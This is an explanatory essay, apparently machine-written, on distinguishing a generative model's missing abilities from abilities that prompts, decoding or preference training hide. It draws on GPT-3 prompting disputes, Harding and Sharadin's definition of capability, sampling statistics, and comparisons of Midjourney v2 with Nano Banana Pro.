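# Whether a generative model lacks an ability or only fails to show it when sampled

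## What it means to lack an ability and what it means not to show it

A generative model is a computer program trained on many examples to produce new text, pictures or other material. People find out what such a model can do mostly by prompting it and looking at the output. When the model doesn't produce what they asked for, it is often still able to. The prompt may have been poor, or later training may have made the output so unlikely that nobody sees it. Users of GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, had a saying that sampling can prove that a model has some knowledge, but not that it lacks it. Researchers have since looked for better evidence, and one proposal from December 2025 has a model describe an existing output in words and then generate from its own description. Judging such evidence requires a definition of "ability" that fits a machine and some knowledge of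 how a model gets from a prompt to an output.

### From a prompt to a sample

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, usually tens of thousands of them. A formula called the softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. A token $i$ with score $z_i$ gets the probability

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

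where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. This drawing is sampling, and it is why the same prompt can give a different answer each time.

The $T$ in the formula is the temperature. If one token scores three points higher than another, it is about 20 times as likely to be drawn at a temperature of 1, about 400 times as likely at 0.5, and about 4.5 times as likely at 2. A higher temperature therefore spreads the draw more evenly across tokens. At zero, the software takes the top-scoring token at every step, so every run gives the same answer. Other settings limit the draw to the highest-scoring tokens, such as the top 40. The whole process of turning scores into text is called decoding.

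Many image generators are diffusion models. In training, the network learns to remove random noise that the developers have added to real pictures. To make a new picture, it starts from pure noise and removes some at each step, with the prompt steering the result. The randomness comes mainly from the starting noise. Such a model also makes some pictures likely and others unlikely for a given prompt, but there is no table of scores to read, so people usually learn about the probabilities by generating many pictures. A setting called guidance works somewhat like temperature. High guidance ties pictures closely to the prompt and makes them more alike. Some other image generators build a picture token by token, much as a language model builds a sentence.

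A model turns a prompt into scores through internal states, long lists of numbers that each layer of the network computes from the layer before. These states can hold information that never reaches the output. To look for it, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that takes an internal state and predicts some property, such as whether the sentence in the prompt is true. *XCOMPS* (2025), a multilingual test of conceptual knowledge, distinguishes three ways of examining a language model: asking it outright, comparing the probabilities it assigns to two sentences, and probing. It treats probing as a direct measure of what the model knows, which is generous, because a successful probe shows only that a classifier can find the information in the states. The model may not use that information when it generates text.

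Training can also shift the probabilities later on. A base model, fresh from its first training on raw data, imitates that data. Developers then usually apply preference training. In the common version, people compare pairs of outputs, a second model learns to predict their verdicts as a numerical reward, and further training pushes the generator toward high rewards while penalising it for drifting from the base model. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, give the standard formula for the ideal result:

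$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\,\exp(\beta\, r(x,y))$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ an output, $r$ its reward, and $\beta$ a number that grows as the penalty for drifting gets weaker. Suppose the base model finds two outputs equally likely, and their rewards are one point apart. When $\beta$ is 1, the output with the higher reward ends up 2.7 times as likely as the other. When $\beta$ is 10, it ends up 22,000 times as likely. The formula multiplies each output's probability under the base model by a positive number, so it can make an output very unlikely but never impossible, and it can't give any chance to an output that had none. Real training adjusts a network's weights and follows the formula only roughly, so preference training tends to behave this way but isn't guaranteed to.

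### Four explanations for one missing recipe

Suppose someone asks a chatbot a hundred times for "a cold soup for a hot day", hoping for chłodnik, a Polish beetroot soup with soured milk. The chatbot suggests gazpacho every time.

The model may never have learned about chłodnik because its training data contained no recipes for it, or too few to learn from. If so, the model will produce an invented recipe when asked for chłodnik, and rewording the request won't help unless the user includes the recipe in the prompt.

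A model may also have an ability that a particular prompt does not bring out. For example, its training data might include many chłodnik recipes, all on pages about Polish cooking, while phrases like "a cold soup for a hot day" appear mostly above gazpacho recipes. A prompt using that phrase may then produce gazpacho, even though a request for a cold Polish soup readily produces chłodnik. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a long survey of large general-purpose models, says this makes it hard to list a model's abilities, because users can phrase the same task in many ways and slight variations can change the model's behaviour significantly.

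A third possibility is that the model gives chłodnik a very low probability even though the prompt is fair. Suppose the base model would have offered it one time in twenty, but raters slightly preferred familiar recipes, and preference training cut the figure to one in a million. The chance of seeing chłodnik in a hundred tries is then about one in ten thousand. This case overlaps with that of the poor prompt, since in both the recipe is improbable given what the user typed. But better wording is enough to fix a poor prompt, whereas after heavy preference training even a request for "a cold soup that few people know" may still produce gazpacho.

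Finally, the decoding procedure may keep an answer from appearing. The model gives gazpacho a probability of 60 per cent and chłodnik 15 per cent, but at temperature zero the software always picks the most likely answer, so chłodnik never appears despite being second. Faults in the test have a similar effect. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) lists unstable generation, ambiguous wording and errors in extracting the answer, and therefore calls a single failed item "an observation rather than a diagnosis".

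A hundred samples that all answer gazpacho are equally consistent with all four explanations, so drawing a hundred more would not help much. Asking for chłodnik by name tests whether the model learned it. Reading the model's probabilities, where the developer allows it, shows whether decoding discarded the answer. Comparing the model with its base model shows whether preference training made the answer less likely, though companies often don't release their base models.

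### Three things called collapse

When a model's outputs crowd into a few types, this is usually called mode collapse. A mode is a peak in a probability distribution. The term comes from generative adversarial networks (GANs), a kind of image generator that Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014. One network, the generator, turns random numbers into pictures. A second network learns to tell these pictures from real ones, and the two train against each other. The generator can fool the second network with only a few convincing types of picture. After training on photographs of cats, dogs and horses, it may produce only cats. If no random numbers would make it produce a horse, it lacks the ability to do so.

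People now also use the term "mode collapse" for a preference-trained model that repeats itself. In *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) show that several existing training methods made image generators produce pictures with similar faces, styles, layouts and tones, even when the prompts varied. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) gives an example for text. If a person has no strong preference between two synonyms, the ideal preference-trained model will still choose one of them nearly every time, which does not mean that it has lost the ability to use the other.

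The undated note *Generative AI mode collapse* describes chatbots that steer unrhymed poems into rhyme, and adds that temperature becomes useless because the outputs look the same at every setting. "Useless" is a slight overstatement. If training has put one token's logit ten points above a good alternative's, the alternative comes up about once in 22,000 draws at temperature 1 and once in 150 at temperature 2. But temperature 2 also raises the probability of thousands of tokens that make no sense in the sentence. Collapse also doesn't always happen. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that language models can also produce outputs more varied than the data they should match.

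"Model collapse" is a different subject: the decline of models that train on the output of earlier models. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 28 publications on it and found eight definitions. One of these, in which real types of data disappear or blur together, is sometimes also called mode collapse, which makes the two subjects easy to confuse. But research on model collapse is about what future models will learn from a web full of generated text, not what an existing model could produce if prompted differently.

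### Competence and performance

In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, what a speaker knows of a language, from performance, what the speaker says on a given occasion. A native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" has made a slip but still knows the past tense of "swim". Someone who speaks only English cannot follow a sentence in Mandarin because they don't know the language. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) explains the distinction and argues for applying it to machines.

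Psychologists apply this definition by removing whatever might be hiding an ability and then testing for it. Infants drop their toys as if they did not understand gravity. Researchers suspected that the cause was poor motor control, so they used a test that required none and showed infants objects that seemed to float. The infants stared longer at these than at properly supported objects, which suggests they expected things to fall. The same approach can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees do not learn to speak, but their vocal tract might be the reason, so one project taught a chimpanzee called Nim sign language instead. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never acquired the grammar. Because signing does not depend on the vocal tract, this was much stronger evidence of a missing ability than the failure to speak.

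Some obstacles to showing an ability are specific to language models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) mentions a base model that cannot answer in the format of a psychological test about false beliefs, but may show the relevant competence in the probabilities it assigns to alternative endings. Models are also often tested without the instructions and practice trials that human subjects tend to get.

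The weakness of this distinction is that it includes no criterion for when to stop looking for hidden obstacles behind a model's failure. A researcher can always suppose another one, and then no failure would count as evidence that the model lacks the ability. The distinction needs an account of what competence in a model would consist of.

### Reliable success, if the model tried

The simplest account of ability, that a model can do whatever some input makes it do, is too broad. *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, by the philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024), shows this with an imaginary program called UNIFORM, which ignores its input and picks every token at random with equal chances. With a vocabulary of 50,000, any given ten-token sentence has about one chance in $10^{47}$ of appearing. Because the chance is not zero, UNIFORM could answer any question correctly,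 yet it obviously has no ability to answer questions.

Real models can also be made to produce almost any output if someone searches hard enough for the right input. In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) used a search algorithm to find prompts of up to ten tokens to place in front of passages from Wikipedia. These prompts made the true next token the model's top choice at least 97 per cent of the time, and prompts of four tokens or fewer made some of the least likely tokens the most likely. A prompt can also simply contain the answer. Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024) faced this problem in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* when defining memorisation, since a model that is good at repeating will repeat any text it is given. They therefore require the prompt to be shorter than the text. This rules out copying, but the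 test is meant to detect stored text, and a model can pass it without any when given a prompt like "count from 1 to 1000". They leave such cases in a grey area.

Requiring reliable success rules out UNIFORM, but it doesn't rule out a model that is reliably right by coincidence. If the prompt is "Whatever I ask, output 57. What is 23 + 34?", the model gives the right sum every time without doing any addition. Harding and Sharadin cite a real case in BERT, an early language model from Google. It scored well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another, largely by using crude rules such as answering yes when the two shared enough words. Its scores fell once researchers wrote examples in which those rules gave wrong answers.

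So they add the condition that a model has an ability if, in some circumstances, it reliably succeeds whenever it "tries". A model tries to do something when aiming at that thing is the best explanation of its output, which does not imply that it has wishes or a will. Their practical test has two parts. The output should change when something that matters to the task changes, and stay the same when something irrelevant changes. For addition, replacing 23 with 24 should change the answer, and replacing "+" with "plus" should not. The "output 57" prompt fails the first part, and a prompt for a random number between 50 and 60 that happens to produce 57 fails the second.

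In the soup example, a chatbot that answers with gazpacho whatever dish the user names has not tried to make chłodnik, so its answers are little evidence of whether it could. A chatbot that responds to the name with a beetroot soup but gets the method badly wrong, over many wordings, has tried and failed, which is proper evidence that it lacks the ability. The test is easier to run on sums than on recipes or pictures, where sampling changes the output anyway and someone has to decide what counts as "the same". Harding and Sharadin accept that the test is too coarse for some abilities and that researchers may also need to look at internal states.

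They also define the model narrowly, as the function that computes the scores. They treat the prompt, the temperature and the other decoding settings as circumstances that an evaluator should vary. An answer lost in decoding therefore never counts against the model, though it may well count against a product whose users cannot change the settings. They do allow for a narrower kind of ability that holds only in a given deployment.

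Preference training is the harder case. Harding and Sharadin hold that for most abilities it changes how often a model tries but not what happens when it does. They point out that it makes few changes compared with the first training, that a little further training undoes it, and that suitable prompts get around it. They also raise an objection to their own view. If preference training were so perfect that no prompt could get the model to attempt hate speech, "if it tried, it would succeed" might still be true, yet most people would say the ability was gone. A possible repair is to require that some action leading to success be practically available to the model, which for a text model means that the action has a reasonable probability. That makes ability a matter of degree, and someone has to choose the cut-offs. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) uses two. A correct answer is practically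 impossible below the lower cut-off and reliable above the higher one, with an unstable region in between.

Dierking and colleagues found evidence that training can weaken a model's ability, not only its tendency to use it. They used multiple-choice questions to train three language models toward one side of cultural-value scales, such as individualism against collectivism. As training went on, the models chose that side by default and also became worse at following an explicit instruction to answer from the other side. To test whether the models were unable to follow the instruction or just didn't follow it, the researchers asked them only to identify which of two answers expressed the other view. On most of the questions where the instruction had failed, the models failed at this too, which suggests that they lacked the ability.

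But the loss was shallow. Some versions that no longer chose the opposing answer could still argue for it in their own words, at least until they were trained further. And when the researchers gave the trained Llama-3.1 models a little practice at recognising the two views, their rates of recognising the views and following the instruction both rose from near zero to over 90 per cent on new questions, while their default mostly stayed the same. Harding and Sharadin count success after very little extra training as indirect evidence that the ability was already there. However, the practice questions were worded much like the instructions, so some of the recovery may come from the models learning the format.

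## GPT-3 and the failures that better prompts undid

When OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, its first users could only write prompts for it. They could not train it further for a particular task, which they had often done with its predecessor, GPT-2. GPT-3 was a base model, so it treated a prompt as the opening of some document and continued it. It might follow a question with an answer, more questions, or a knock-knock joke. Users learned to write openings that the text they wanted would naturally follow. To get a simple summary of a difficult passage, for instance, they wrote that a second-grader had asked what it meant.

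This experience led to the saying that sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not its absence. Its defenders compared testing GPT-3 to giving a child an IQ test. A child will hardly ever get a high score by accident, but one who is bored, frightened of the psychologist or not fluent in the language can easily get a low one. Similarly, a few per cent of adults surveyed will agree that lizard people rule the earth, and some will report that they have had a fatal heart attack, but nobody concludes that these people can't think. The defenders therefore expected critics to try several prompts, check the sampling settings and look at where an output went wrong before claiming that GPT-3 couldn't do something.

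GPT-3's training could lead it to perform below its ability. nost (2021), in *larger language models may disappoint you [or, an eternally unfinished draft]*, points out that the model learned to predict text written by thousands of people, including their mistakes. If a prompt looks like the work of a careless student, a wrong answer may be the best prediction of what comes next.

### Translation, word meanings and biased answers

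OpenAI's tests suggested that GPT-3 translated much better when the prompt included solved examples. In *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, Reynolds and McDonell (2021) checked this for French-to-English translation on two of the smaller versions of GPT-3, using BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation matches one by a human. With OpenAI's prompt format, the larger of the two scored 18.7 without examples and 27.9 with ten. Reynolds and McDonell then tried a format that consisted of "French:", the sentence to translate, and "English:". With this format, the same version scored 33.3 without examples and 33.4 with ten. It scored only 27.6 with one example, because GPT-3 often continued as if the example and the new sentence belonged to one story.

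Ten pairs of sentences are too few to teach French, so GPT-3 must have learned to translate in training, and the examples mainly showed it which task to do. nost describes a further experiment that supports this. Many of the low scores without examples came from outputs that were not translations, such as a blank line or a repeat of the French sentence. In Harding and Sharadin's terms, the model had not tried. The new format was not always better, though. With the smaller version of the model, it scored 23.5 without examples, slightly less than OpenAI's format scored with ten.

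Better prompts helped less on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, such as "The French doors admit onto the yard" and "He admitted his errors". Guessing gets half the items right, and GPT-3 did no better in OpenAI's tests. Users soon reported that better prompts took it above 70 per cent, but Brockman (2023), in *So It Turns Out that Davinci Has Always Been Able to Do*, found a smaller gain. His prompts contained ten solved examples and had the model write down what the word meant in each sentence before comparing the two. The original GPT-3 got 60 per cent at best. On a test with hundreds of items, that is clearly better than guessing, so GPT-3 had some relevant information that it had not used with OpenAI's prompt. But BERT, a model less than a hundredth of its size, got about 69 per cent after further training on the task, and 60 per cent is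 not the reliable success that most definitions of ability require.

The layout of the prompt could also change scores a lot. A later version of GPT-3, text-davinci-002, scored 39 per cent when Brockman wrote the examples as plain text and 63 per cent when he put them into JSON, a data format. OthersideAI's *Re-Running Word in Context* (2023), which adds models from other companies, reports a similar jump for Anthropic's claude-instant-v1, from 51 to 70 per cent. Someone who tried only plain text would have concluded that neither model could do the task.

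Sometimes a model's answers improve without any change to the prompt. *Calibrate Before Use* (2021) describes a way to correct a model's tendency to favour one answer whatever the question. The method measures this bias by giving the model an input with no content, such as "N/A". Suppose a model sorts film reviews into positive and negative, and gives "positive" a probability of 80 per cent when the review is just "N/A". If it then gives "positive" 70 per cent for a real review, the review has moved it towards "negative". Dividing each probability by its value for "N/A" gives 0.7/0.8, or about 0.9, for "positive" and 0.3/0.2, or 1.5, for "negative", so the corrected answer is "negative". The method raised accuracy by up to 30 percentage points on GPT-3 and GPT-2. Since the correction contains no information about any particular input, the improvement must come from information already in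 the model's probabilities.

Other failures came from GPT-3 receiving text as tokens, not as individual letters or digits. A number such as 70710 could be encoded as one token or as several different combinations of tokens. Users found that GPT-3 did arithmetic several times better when they wrote numbers with commas, and that it solved more anagrams when they put spaces between the letters.

### The common-sense tests

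The best-known dispute about GPT-3 concerned common sense. Marcus and Davis (2020) argued in *MIT Technology Review* that GPT-3 did not comprehend what it wrote. OpenAI had not given them access to the model, so a colleague, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran their tests. They used about 80 prompts, most of them run at two temperatures. Marcus and Davis list all 157 results in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* and count 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers.

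Marcus and Davis first tried their prompts on AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game that used a version of GPT-3, and dropped every prompt the game handled well. GPT-3 itself then gave reasonable answers to about half of the remaining prompts. Defenders of GPT-3 cited this result as a case of failures disappearing under proper testing. The prompts were the same in both tests, but the game's developers had trained their version further on adventure stories and used their own sampling settings. The result is therefore good evidence that a product can fail where the model underneath would succeed, but it is not evidence about rewording prompts. Nor does it show how often GPT-3 succeeded at common-sense reasoning in general, because Marcus and Davis kept no record of the prompts they dropped, and they call their own totals "essentially meaningless".

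One prompt describes an eight-year-old whose mother was in Barcelona and whose father was in Tokyo at the time of the birth. GPT-3 completed the prompt with Barcelona as the birthplace at temperature 0 and Tokyo at temperature 0.7. The model's top-scoring continuation was correct, so the error came from random sampling.

Another prompt has someone with a bad cold add a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice, sniff it, smell nothing and drink it. At temperature 0, GPT-3 continued the text with the drinker dying, and at 0.7 with the drinker becoming very sick. The prompt may explain this failure, but sampling can't. In fiction, a character who can't smell a suspicious drink and swallows it anyway usually comes to harm. GPT-3 may have been predicting a story, or it may have had the facts about grape juice wrong. Asking it directly whether grape juice is poisonous would have helped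 to distinguish between these explanations.

Two years later the blogger Scott Alexander took six prompts that GPT-3 had failed and ran them on a newer version, which answered four correctly. His Astral Codex Ten post *My Bet* describes a cycle in which critics say that some task requires true intelligence and a larger model then does it. Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, replied that retesting only the failures can reveal improvement but not decline. They ran 80 of the original examples on the newer version and counted 40 successes (50 per cent), compared with 45 per cent in 2020. Some answers had become worse, including one to a question about six frogs on a log, minus two and plus three, which GPT-3 correctly answered as seven in 2020 and the 2022 version answered as five.

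With one sample for each prompt, a difference of five points could easily be luck, and so could the answer about the frogs. A later model's success wouldn't settle the dispute either, because the earlier model may have had the ability but received a poor prompt, or it may have lacked the ability until OpenAI trained it further. Only a better result from the earlier model can distinguish between these explanations.

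### When a success is misleading

A success can also have more than one cause. A LessWrong forum user reported that GPT-3 could tell sensible questions from nonsense if the prompt told it to answer nonsense with "yo be real". Davis (2022) suspected that it was instead separating common questions from unusual ones. He changed the prompt to allow "I don't know" as a third answer, added three examples, and asked questions that were odd but meaningful. GPT-3 answered "yo be real" when he asked whether there are as many muses as planets in the solar system, and "I don't know" when he asked whether anyone in Minneapolis plays the clarinet. Davis concluded that GPT-3 did better than chance but was "certainly not reliable", and noted that the sample was very small.

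One pair of his questions is a small version of Harding and Sharadin's test, which checks whether the output changes when something relevant changes. GPT-3 correctly answered that a solar eclipse would be visible in Buffalo on April 8, 2024, but it also answered that one would be visible on April 7. Without the second question, the first answer would have looked like knowledge of the eclipse.

Repeated sampling also produces successes by luck. If a model answers a question correctly one time in ten, the chance of at least one correct answer in 20 tries is $1-0.9^{20}$, or 88 per cent. Researchers call this probability pass@k, where k is the number of tries. *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3*, a discussion from the period, warns that people were retrying until they got a good answer and sharing only that one. Critics could be selective too. *Some more GPT-3 Experiments* describes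 its results as "somewhat cherry-picked for failure" and leaves out about ten runs of one story in which GPT-3 was right.

A correct answer after several tries is stronger evidence of an ability when the answer is harder to guess. A correct translation of a long sentence is strong evidence even on the fifteenth try, because random errors would practically never produce it, while a correct yes-or-no answer on the second try is almost no evidence. The comparison with an IQ test supports the saying because nobody gets a high score on a whole test by accident, but many of the demonstrations on either side used one question at a time.

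### Parity and rhyme

GPT-3's defenders accepted that it lacked some abilities. One was parity, the task of deciding whether a string of zeros and ones, such as 1101, contains an odd or even number of ones. In the forum thread *how well can the gpt architecture solve the parity task*, a respondent answers that GPT-3 can't do this. The respondent put a space between the digits to avoid tokenization problems, then read the probabilities GPT-3 gave to the two possible answers. They were generally about 50:50, and adding more examples to the prompt did not change them.

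Probabilities of 50:50 are better evidence than a long list of wrong answers would have been. If the model had computed the right answer and only lost it in sampling, that answer would still have had the higher probability, and if it had applied the rule backwards, the wrong answer would have. The even split suggests that nothing in the model's calculation was tracking the number of ones, at least with that kind of prompt. This is also to be expected, because GPT-3 did a fixed amount of calculation for each token it produced, and parity depends on every digit. Changing any one digit changes the answer, so an estimate based on only some of them is no better than a guess.

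But the respondent adds that GPT-3 might manage if the prompt made it write out steps, which the respondent calls "somewhat cheating". Other users later reported that it could follow such a procedure with occasional mistakes. So the evidence supports the narrower claim that GPT-3 couldn't work out parity in a single step. Whether it could do parity at all depends on whether we count the written steps as part of the model's work.

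GPT-3 had similar trouble with rhyme. It could define and discuss rhymes and reproduce common pairs, but it failed when users asked for new rhymes or gave it particular words to rhyme. Many people tried and failed to find a prompt that would fix this. Some of them wanted to refute the theory that GPT-3 had little chance to learn rhyme because tokens conceal how words are spelled, and therefore much of how they sound. Years of failed prompts would not prove on their own that a model lacks an ability, but they are much more convincing alongside an explanation that predicts which tasks will fail and which small changes will help, as spacing out the letters did for anagrams.

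### Which prompts should count

If we take literally the standard that any working prompt is enough to show an ability, we can never conclude that a model lacks that ability, because no finite number of failures rules out a prompt that would work. The standard is also far too easy to meet, since some prompts contain the answer or force the model to give it.

A tester can give away the answer less obviously by choosing among many prompts. Suppose a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin. With one prompt, it will get about 50 right. With the best of 1,000 prompts, it will get about 66 right, purely because of the selection. On 100 new questions, that same prompt will get only about 50 right. Testers can avoid this error by choosing the prompt on one set of questions and reporting its score on another. If they instead chose a separate prompt for every question after looking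 at the answers, even this model could get a perfect score.

This suggests a reasonable version of the standard, in which the same prompt should work on new cases and give the model no information about the answer to any particular case. The "French:" and "English:" format passes because it adds no information about the correct translation. Asking a model to explain two uses of a word before comparing them also passes. So does a prompt that spells out a procedure for parity, but because the prompt supplies the method, success shows only that the model can carry out the method, not that it could have found it. Under this version, a claim that a model lacks an ability can be tested, though only against the prompts people have thought of, and it becomes stronger the more thoroughly people have searched for a prompt that works.

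nost has a different objection, which is that working on a prompt brings in human knowledge. The person who keeps rewriting it uses an understanding of language and of the task, so the result measures a human and a machine together. nost accepts that a model must know how to do a task if one prompt works for every variation of it. But comparisons become unfair when testers spend days on prompts for a large model and minutes on a small one.

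nost also doubts that GPT-3 had abilities in the sense that people do. After reading tens of thousands of outputs from such models, nost saw them get the same facts right, then wrong, then right again, and found "no single, stable trove of skills" behind them. Sorting shows what this means. GPT-3 sorted lists of five whole numbers correctly 28 per cent of the time when a user described the task in ordinary English, 50 per cent with ten examples, and 76 per cent when the prompt looked like documentation for the programming language Python. The Python prompt contained no advice about how to sort.

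A defender of the saying would say that GPT-3 can sort short lists and that the first prompt failed to bring this out. GPT-3 may also have had no general method and drawn on the many short sorted lists in programming tutorials. Testing it on longer lists and unusual items would help to decide, because a general method should still work on them. Either way, someone who relies on the model needs to know about both the 28 per cent and the 76 per cent. An ability that appears only in Python documentation is real, but it is misleading to describe it as "can sort lists". nost wrote the post as a draft and said when publishing it that some of its claims no longer held up, but this problem doesn't depend on them.

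nost's preferred alternative was to train the model a little on the task, which tells it what the tester wants more directly than a prompt can. Most of GPT-3's scores from prompts were only about as good as those of BERT-Large, a model 500 times smaller, after such training. Either GPT-3 could do much more than the prompts revealed, or its extra size had added little. As nost says, prompting alone could not show which.

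### What zero successes in many samples show

A run of failures on one prompt does allow an exact conclusion, though a limited one. Suppose that each sample has a probability $p$ of containing some output. The chance that $n$ independent samples all lack it is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the largest value of $p$ that is still reasonably compatible with seeing nothing:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

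The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The upper limit is about 3 per cent after 100 samples without a success, and about 1 per cent after 300.

In the soup example, 100 answers of gazpacho would practically rule out that the chatbot still offers chłodnik one time in twenty, because at that rate it would give 100 answers without chłodnik only 0.6 per cent of the time. They would not rule out one time in a thousand or one in a million. Lowering the limit to one in a million takes about three million samples, and even then the limit applies only to that prompt and those settings, not to a request for a cold Polish soup. The samples must also be independent. A hundred runs at temperature 0 amount to one sample, and a hundred requests in a single conversation influence each other.

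Shigemura (2026), in *Learned but Not Expressed*, shows how easily people can read more into a zero. The study looked for "non-causal" solutions, in which a problem disappears through divine intervention, unexplained coincidence or for no reason at all. Shigemura gave GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro ten scenarios, such as a conflict between people or a shortage of time. Each scenario had one prompt that asked for a short story and one that asked for practical advice. Each model answered every prompt five times, which made 300 outputs. None contained a non-causal solution, and the study gives an upper limit of 1.2 per cent. (This is a little above the 1 per cent from the formula because Shigemura used a two-sided interval, which leaves 2.5 per cent at the upper end instead of 5.)

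In a separate check, Shigemura asked the models directly for examples of non-causal solutions, and they produced them in 80 to 87 per cent of 90 trials. Shigemura concludes that the models have the ability but that their training, probably including preference training, suppresses it in ordinary use.

The design does not support that much, because the 1.2 per cent limit applies to the average over 20 prompts and three models. Each model was sampled only five times per prompt, and zero out of five is compatible with a rate as high as 45 per cent. Half of the outputs were also practical advice, in which hardly anyone would recommend a miracle. For the remaining 150 outputs, which were stories, the limit is about 2.4 per cent.

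The study also has no figure for how often such endings ought to appear. Human writers given the same prompts might produce very few, since writing teachers warn against them, and then there would be nothing to explain. Without a base model for comparison, the zero can't show that preference training suppressed anything either. Shigemura classified all the outputs alone and counted doubtful cases as causal if the solution made sense within the story's world, which pushes the total towards zero. Listing divine intervention as an example, as in the check, is a different task from writing a story that ends with it. Asking for such a story would have been a better test, and today's chatbots would very likely pass it. The study's safest finding is that these models seldom end stories this way unless asked.

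### Calculating a probability instead of sampling

For a text that the tester already has, there is often no need to wait for it to appear. The tester can feed the model the prompt followed by the text and read off the probability of each token as it comes. Multiplying them gives the probability that the model would have produced exactly that text:

$$P(\text{text} \mid \text{prompt}) = \prod_{i=1}^{m} P(t_i \mid \text{prompt}, t_1, \ldots, t_{i-1})$$

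Here $t_1$ to $t_m$ are the tokens of the text. If there are 20 tokens, each with a probability of 0.5, the product $P$ is $0.5^{20}$, or about one in 1.05 million. A tester would need roughly $0.69/P$ samples, or about 730,000, to have an even chance of seeing the text at least once. Calculating $P$ directly gives the same information in one pass through the 20 tokens. It also distinguishes a probability of one in a million from one in a billion, which would both look like zero in any ordinary experiment.

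The probability of each token shows which tokens make a text unlikely. If the first token of a 20-token text has a probability of 0.001 and the others 0.99 each, the whole text has a probability of about one in 1,200, so 100 samples will probably miss it. But if the user types the first token, the model will complete the rest 83 per cent of the time. Users of GPT-3 relied on this when they wrote the first words of the answer themselves. If a model almost always produces a recipe for chłodnik once the prompt names the soup, it has learned the recipe and was only unlikely to choose that soup.

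Researchers who study how much training text a model has memorised use the same method. They give the model the start of a passage and calculate the probability $P$ of the true continuation. The chance of getting that continuation at least once in $n$ samples is $1-(1-P)^n$. If $P$ is 20 per cent, ten samples at temperature 1 have an 89 per cent chance of including it, even when its first token is only the model's second choice and a test at temperature 0 would miss it.

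A low probability for one text is still weak evidence that the model lacks the idea behind it, because most ideas can be worded in thousands of ways. If 10,000 wordings of an answer each have a probability of one in a million, the model gives that answer about once in 100 samples. One in a million is also far above chance for a text of 20 tokens. UNIFORM, the imaginary program that picks tokens at random, would produce the text about once in $10^{94}$ tries. Much of that difference exists only because the text is good English, so it is more useful to compare the text with a false sentence of similar length and style. If the model gives "Chłodnik is made with beetroot" a much higher probability than "Chłodnik is made with pumpkin", it has probably learned something about the soup, even if it never outputs either sentence.

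The method requires access to the probabilities, which companies often restrict, and the tester has to know what to look for. It is also harder to apply to models that write out long reasoning before they answer, because the probability of the answer depends on that reasoning. An exact figure would have to add up every line of reasoning the model might write. In practice testers sample some of them, which brings back the limit of about 3/n for answers that never appear.

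## Midjourney's old pictures and Nano Banana Pro

Companies that sell image generators don't usually let users calculate how likely a model was to produce a given picture, so most of the evidence about what such a model can do comes from the pictures it makes. Fernando Borretti's essay *Coarse is Better* (2025) compares pictures from two 2022 generators, Midjourney v2 and OpenAI's DALL-E 2, with pictures a friend made by putting the same prompts into Google's Nano Banana Pro. Borretti found the new model much better at making images but "infinitely worse at making art". On the forum Hacker News, the writer Gwern proposed testing whether the prompts or the model made the art worse by having the new model describe the old pictures and then generate pictures from its descriptions.

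### Seven old prompts in a new model

Midjourney v2 was the company's default model from April to July 2022. Midjourney's *Legacy Features* page describes it as "creative, colorful, and painterly with low coherency", meaning that the parts of a picture often did not fit together. Nano Banana Pro came out on 20 November 2025. In a blog post that day, Simon Willison (2025) quoted Google's documentation, which advertises advanced reasoning, high resolution and legible text. The model's predecessor, Nano Banana, could already follow long lists of instructions. In an example from the blog post *Nano Banana Pro* (2025), the prompt specified kittens placed by the rule of thirds, with eyes of two colours to match their fur, and no text. Nano Banana met all of these requirements.

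In one prompt, Borretti asked for "electron contours" in the style of Italian futurism, a movement whose artists painted speed and machines. He specified oil on canvas and the year 1922, and ended with "trending on ArtStation", a website where digital artists show their work. Midjourney v2 produced red and gold abstract shapes on a dark blue background, which Borretti found vivid and compelling, though not quite like futurism. Nano Banana Pro produced muted red and blue ellipses in front of machinery, inside a golden frame. Borretti accepted that this was in the right style but complained that the colours were dull.

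Another prompt was for the poets Attar and Ferdowsi in a dream garden, as a Persian miniature of about 1300 "from the British Museum". Midjourney v2 showed a man in a green robe and a shorter man in gold on a floating island, above a cobalt-blue landscape. Nano Banana Pro made a photograph of a generic Persian miniature in a display case. It treated a prompt for a portrait of Ada Lovelace by the painter Dante Gabriel Rossetti, "auctioned by Christie's", the same way, making a photograph of a framed painting in a gallery with a Christie's book on a table. Borretti conceded that he had got what he asked for, but the woman did not look like one of Rossetti's, and he thought Midjourney v2 had got that look right.

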